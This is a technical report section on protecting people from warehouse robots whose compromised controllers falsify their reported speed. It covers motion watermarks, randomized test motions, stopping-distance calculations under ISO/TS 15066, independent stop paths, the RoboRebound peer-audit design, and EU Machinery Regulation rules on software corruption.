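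Watermarks can also help with swapped identities. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) describes a roadside unit that must match each car's network address to a car in its camera's view. Each car adds its own private signal to its motion, and the unit looks for the car whose observed movement fits that signal. The researchers tested this with miniature vehicles at Texas A&M University and then on the road. In a warehouse, the method could re-identify a robot when dirt or a load covers its marker, but a robot with an altered controller might not add its assigned signal.

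### Scheduled test motions

A test motion is larger and less frequent than a watermark. A single 10 cm swerve like the one described earlier is easy to recognise, so the vehicle can drive normally the rest of the time. However, the swerve needs free space on both sides, so the safety layer has to choose places without people nearby.

The interval between tests determines how long a replay can go undetected. With one test every five minutes, a replay that starts at a random moment continues for two and a half minutes on average before the next test. That is far too long near people, so test motions are better suited to confirming that the camera works before the vehicle enters a shared area.

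The tests also have to be unpredictable. If the vehicle always swerves left at the same place, a recording of an earlier trip contains the correct movement. If the vehicle chooses left or right at random, a recording has a 50% chance of matching one test and about a 6% chance of matching all four in a set of four. Randomizing the timing lowers the chance further, because the recorded swerve would also have to occur at the right moment.

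## Stopping the robot in time after a mismatch

Whichever check raises the alarm, the vehicle keeps moving until its brakes stop it. The time from falsification to standstill includes detection, transmission of the alarm, the decision to stop, and braking. Suppose that in the large falsification, detection takes 0.5 seconds, transmission and decision together take 0.2 seconds, and the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s².

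| Stage | Time | Travel at the real 1.0 m/s | Travel expected at the reported 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s | 0.50 m | Not counted |
| Transmission and decision | 0.2 s | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking | 1.0 s | 0.50 m | 0.03 m |
| Total | 1.7 s | 1.20 m | 0.08 m |

A safety layer that relies on the robot's report leaves the detection delay out of its stopping distance, so it allows 8 cm for a stop that takes 1.2 m.

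The cumulative sum takes a little over a second to detect the small falsification. If detection takes 1.2 seconds, the vehicle travels 0.64 m in total, including 0.48 m before the alarm. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the total distance by 0.25 m in the large falsification but only 0.04 m in the small one, where faster detection helps much more.

The detection delay matters most when the falsification begins near a person. If it begins in an empty aisle, the vehicle may have stopped before anyone comes close.

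### Robot speed in the separation formula

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula for the protective separation distance S_p from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robot arms that share a workspace with people:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Effect of robot speed |
|---|---|---|
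| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | Indirect, through the stopping time |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers while it reacts | Proportional to speed |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while it brakes | Grows with the square of speed |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before detection | None |
| Z_d | Uncertainty of the person's position | None |
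| Z_r | Uncertainty of the robot's position | None |

In the constant-value version, S_h = 1.6 · (T_r + T_s), where 1.6 m/s is the person's speed, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time. (The article omits the brackets, but its integral form shows they are needed.) S_r is the robot's speed times T_r. For steady braking, S_s is the robot's speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.

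The following sums leave out C, Z_d and Z_r:

| Speed used | S_h | S_r | S_s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 0.25 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.05 m | 0.03 m | 0.80 m |
| Real 1.0 m/s | 1.92 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 2.62 m |
| Real 1.0 m/s, with 0.5 s detection added to T_r | 2.72 m | 0.70 m | 0.50 m | 3.92 m |

The largest error is in the person's term, S_h, which the false speed reduces by 1.2 m because a slower vehicle would stop sooner and leave the person less time to walk towards it. The two robot terms fall by only 0.62 m combined.

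A person 0.80 m from a vehicle and walking towards it meets it after 0.31 seconds if the vehicle approaches at 1.0 m/s. Detection takes 0.5 seconds, so a cross-check cannot protect someone who is already that close when the falsification begins. Part of the protection has to come from the distance the vehicle keeps. According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 allows a fixed distance based on worst-case values. For a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the three terms of that distance add up to 4.1 m. A false report cannot shorten it, but the vehicle would have to stop whenever someone came within 4.1 m.

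According to the introduction to ISO 10218-1:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, most of ISO/TS 15066 has moved into Part 2 of ISO 10218. For machinery in general, the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics gives the ISO 13855:2024 formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K is based on the person's approach speed and T is the time the machine needs to stop, so a false robot speed would affect the result through T.

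### A stop command that bypasses the controller

If the safety layer sends its stop command to an altered controller, the controller can acknowledge the command, report a speed of zero and keep driving. The command must therefore reach the motors or brakes by a route that the controller's software cannot block. On the example vehicle, a small receiver running a program that the controller cannot rewrite could operate a relay in the motor supply.

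A stop signal sent by radio might never arrive if the link fails or an intruder jams it. The usual remedy is to send permission to move instead, so that losing the link stops the vehicle. The safety layer renews the permission every 0.1 seconds, and the receiver cuts the motors if no renewal arrives for 0.2 seconds. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 similarly requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

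If the safety layer detects a mismatch just after it has sent a permission, the vehicle keeps its power for another 0.2 seconds, which takes up all the time allowed for transmission. Each permission also needs a signature and a counter, or the controller could record one and replay it to the receiver. An intruder can still halt every vehicle in the building by jamming, but can no longer use jamming to keep a dangerous one moving.

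The ceiling camera can confirm that the robot is braking. During the first half second of braking from 1.0 m/s, its average speed should be 0.75 m/s. The drop of 0.25 m/s is more than four times the camera's error over that window. If the camera measures no drop, the safety layer can sound a warning and stop the other vehicles nearby.

### Slowing, stopping and cutting power

A mismatch does not always call for the hardest possible stop. These are the main choices for a vehicle moving at 1.0 m/s:

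| Response | Travel after the command takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 0.3 m/s at 1 m/s² | 0.46 m until it reaches 0.3 m/s | An altered controller may not obey |
| Brake with the motors at 1 m/s², then cut power | 0.50 m | The motor electronics must work correctly |
| Cut power and apply spring brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | The load may shift or fall |
| Cut power on a vehicle without brakes | About 2.5 m | The vehicle coasts |

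The last figure assumes a rolling resistance of 2% of the vehicle's weight. Spring brakes prevent this coasting because electricity holds them open, so they close when the power fails.

Slowing the vehicle is suitable when it is probably healthy, for example when the camera has briefly lost a marker. It is a poor response to a large speed mismatch, because it relies on the suspect controller to apply the lower speed setting. A controlled stop that cuts the power after a fixed delay has the same problem. If the delay is one second and the controller does not carry out the command, the vehicle travels another metre before the power goes off. When there is good evidence that the reported speed is falsified, the safety layer should cut the power immediately.

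Sudden stops can also be dangerous. A stack of bins 0.4 m deep, with its centre of mass 1 m above its base, tips forward if the deceleration exceeds a fifth of gravity, or about 2 m/s². The spring brakes listed in the table already reach that limit. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, which the Machinery Regulation does not allow, unless its gripper stays closed without electricity. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, describes contacts in which an arm clamps a person who cannot get away. Cutting the power can leave that person trapped, so staff need a way to move the arm by hand.

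Where a vehicle stops also matters, because it can create a new hazard by blocking a fire exit or halting just around a corner from a fast forklift. The operator can mark such places on the map and let a vehicle with a minor fault pass them before stopping, but should not allow this for a vehicle whose reported speed has been falsified.

### What false stops cost

Suppose each false alarm stops a vehicle for two minutes while someone checks it. At 0.9 false alarms an hour, a vehicle loses 3% of its working time. A fleet of fifty has 45 false stops an hour, which take 90 minutes of staff time, so one person can't check them all.

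For the single test with a one-second window, raising the alarm limit from 0.097 to 0.15 m/s cuts the calculated false alarms from 180 an hour to about one every two hours, but it also cuts the share of tests that catch the small falsification from 74% to 19%. The manager sees the drop in false alarms the same day but can't see the loss of detection unless someone falsifies a report.

Himmelsbach and colleagues observe that safety measures have often made shared workspaces less efficient, which makes people less willing to accept them. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* (2023) calls for the shortest possible separation distance to avoid unnecessary slowing. Neither study measured whether operators loosen thresholds after false stops, but operators clearly have an incentive to do so.

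A milder first response reduces some of the pressure to loosen the threshold. If a single failed test only slows the vehicle for a second, 180 false alarms an hour affect three minutes of driving, and the safety layer can reserve the full stop for an alarm from the cumulative sum or a very large residual. The Machinery Regulation also restricts loosening, because it requires the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment and bars operators from changing settings where this could create a hazard. Letting a shift supervisor edit the threshold would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

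### RoboRebound and expiring permission to move

Permission to move can also come from other robots. In *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a design presented at the EuroSys computer systems conference, each robot carries two small trusted processors alongside its main controller. One, the sensor node, sits between the sensors and the controller. The other, the actuator node, sits between the controller and both the motors and the radio. Both nodes run short, fixed programs that the controller cannot change.

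The system works in four steps:

1. The controller logs every sensor reading, motor command and ordinary radio message. The trusted nodes keep a running fingerprint of the data that pass through them. Each new fingerprint is h_new = H(h_old, new entry), where H is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that makes it impractical to alter an entry and still get the same result.
2. At regular intervals, the robot sends its recent log and the authenticated fingerprints to nearby robots. Each auditor runs a copy of the robot's control program on the logged inputs and checks that it produces the logged commands and messages.
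3. If everything matches, the auditor returns a token, a permission that is valid only for that robot and carries a time from that robot's own clock.
4. The actuator node counts the tokens that have not expired. If there are too few, it puts the robot into a safe mode, for example by disconnecting the motors.

The designer chooses f_max, the largest number of compromised robots the system must withstand. Every robot then needs tokens from f_max + 1 others, so at least one comes from an honest auditor. Refusing an audit or driving out of radio range does not help a compromised robot, because its tokens still run out.

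The resulting guarantee is called bounded-time interaction. A compromised robot can misbehave, but its actuator node puts it into safe mode within one token lifetime after it first departs from its program. Nobody can detect that the robot is compromised until it departs from its program.

The example vehicle's altered controller would fail such an audit. The sensor node has recorded wheel readings of 1.0 m/s, and the actuator node has recorded an outgoing report of 0.25 m/s. The auditor's copy of the program turns the same readings into a report of 1.0 m/s, so the vehicle gets no token. If someone has instead made the wheel sensor itself read 0.25 m/s, the sensor node records that value, the program correctly reports it, and the vehicle passes the audit. Detecting this still requires an independent measurement, such as the ceiling camera's.

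Gandhi and colleagues simulated an attack on 25 robots moving as a group towards a destination in a 100 m by 100 m area. After 15 seconds, one compromised robot began sending messages in other robots' names, giving false positions that seemed to block the way. Without RoboRebound, the honest robots stayed away from the destination until the run ended at 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot soon failed its audits and shut down, and the others ended up in roughly the same positions as they did without an attack.

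In other simulations with up to 324 robots, no robots crashed and no honest robot went into safe mode. But most of these runs lasted only 50 seconds, so they provide little evidence of how often a lost radio message would stop an honest robot over a working day.

The team built the trusted nodes into its own wheeled robot, SecBot, and tested them on that hardware, but did not repeat the attack on physical robots.

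| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Price of each trusted processor | About €3 |
| Program length | 106 lines for the sensor node, 145 for the actuator node |
| Highest calculated processor load | 6% for the sensor node, 17% for the actuator node |
| Growth of the log in the 25-robot simulation | About 0.8 kB per second |

Sending that log to four auditors takes about 26 kilobits per second for each robot, plus some overhead. That is more than the robots' own coordination messages needed but small for a modern wireless network.

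The main drawback for a robot near people is the delay before it loses power. The simulated robots requested audits every four seconds, so the token lifetime had to be longer than that. At 1.0 m/s, the example vehicle could travel more than 4 m before losing power, whereas the camera check and the radio permission allow 0.7 m. Gandhi and colleagues mention warehouse robots that reach 8 m/s, which could travel more than 32 m. They accept that the delay may be long enough for a collision and suggest keeping robots further apart. Based on the published figures, auditing every second would raise the actuator node's load to roughly 65%, and the example vehicle could still travel more than a metre.

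The method also needs a control program that always gives the same output for the same input. Small processors would have difficulty processing laser scanner data. Adding the trusted nodes to an existing robot is much harder than designing them into a new one, and an intruder with a soldering iron and enough time could replace them.

The limit on compromised robots is the most serious condition for a fleet that runs identical software. If f_max is 3, each robot needs four tokens, and five compromised robots can issue one another all the tokens they need. A flaw that opens every controller in the building to attackers would easily exceed that number.

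### Redundant channels and random faults

Safety engineers often build a stop function with two channels, so that it still works if one fails. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, rates safety functions by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. Performance level d requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. Category 3 in the same standard describes a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function, which usually means two channels that check each other.

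*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation equipment maker KEBA, explains that the earlier edition of ISO 10218 required level d with category 3. The new edition no longer requires category 3 if the calculated failure rate is low enough. A single reliable channel could then qualify, but there would be no second value to check it against.

A second channel helps against random faults because two independent channels rarely fail at the same moment. But if an intruder loads the same altered program into both channels, they fail together and their false values agree. The same problem arises when both channels read the same encoder and its signal has been falsified, even if their software is unaltered.

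The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 usefully adds cybersecurity requirements, although ISO limits them to matters that affect robot safety. The edition also has clauses on monitoring speed limits, detecting faults, and limiting a robot's stopping time and distance. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a trade article from a robot maker's point of view, counts more than 20 required safety functions, compared with a few in 2011.

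ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, mostly arms. The example vehicle is a driverless industrial truck, which ISO 3691-4 covers. Under either standard, a speed monitor can meet its required failure rate and still let a vehicle travel at 1.0 m/s if the speed it receives is false.

### The EU rules on corruption

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. Under section 1.1.9, the manufacturer must identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not.

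For the example vehicle, the stored wheel circumference would probably count as critical data, since changing it can make the vehicle report only a quarter of its true speed. The evidence of interventions should be stored where the controller cannot rewrite it, for the same reason that the controller's speed reports need an outside check.

Two further rules concern autonomous mobile machinery. Any remote supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement, which a falsified report would prevent. The machine's control system must also perform the safety functions itself, even when the supervisor gives orders. A ceiling camera can therefore give the vehicle another reason to stop, but the vehicle still needs its own means of detecting people and braking.

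| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, third edition | Published February 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Apply from 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Apply from 11 December 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of digital products. Its dates come from Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* asked the European Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and a rule on software logs until that act applies. The signatories argued that the requirements were unclear and that the supporting standards would not be ready until late 2026. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, objected that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so if given more time, and that buyers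 would not be able to tell protected machines from unprotected ones.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, mainly to align it with the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A later note from the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date for the Machinery Regulation as a whole. Manufacturers should check whether the amended text sets a separate date for the corruption rules.

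### Certification of camera-based safety functions

Cameras outside the robot are already used for safety. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe separation monitoring as a task performed by external observer systems. Himmelsbach and colleagues list SafetyEYE, a camera system, among the products on the market in 2021. These systems detect people and obstacles near the robot, which is a different task from checking the robot's own speed reports.

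The most ambitious recent claim comes from NVIDIA, a supplier, whose *Robot Safety* promotes "outside-in" safety, in which building-mounted cameras and AI software supervise several robots and slow or stop them when someone enters a protected area. In one example, cameras watch the inside of a trailer while an autonomous forklift loads it. NVIDIA says the inspection firm TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected this safety concept, but it states no performance level, and inspecting a concept provides less assurance than certifying a finished product. The forklift example also concerns people entering the area, not a forklift that misreports its speed.

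It is hard to show by testing alone that such a system meets level d. To conclude with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about three million hours without one. A hundred installations running around the clock would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, and a change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant. A check that reads a printed marker and compares two speeds is easier to analyse part by part than a neural network that recognises people.

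Even before the camera check is certified, an operator can use it as an extra reason to stop the vehicle. As long as the vehicle's certified functions are unchanged and the camera can only withdraw permission to move, the vehicle is no less protected than it was without the camera, even if the camera misses a mismatch.
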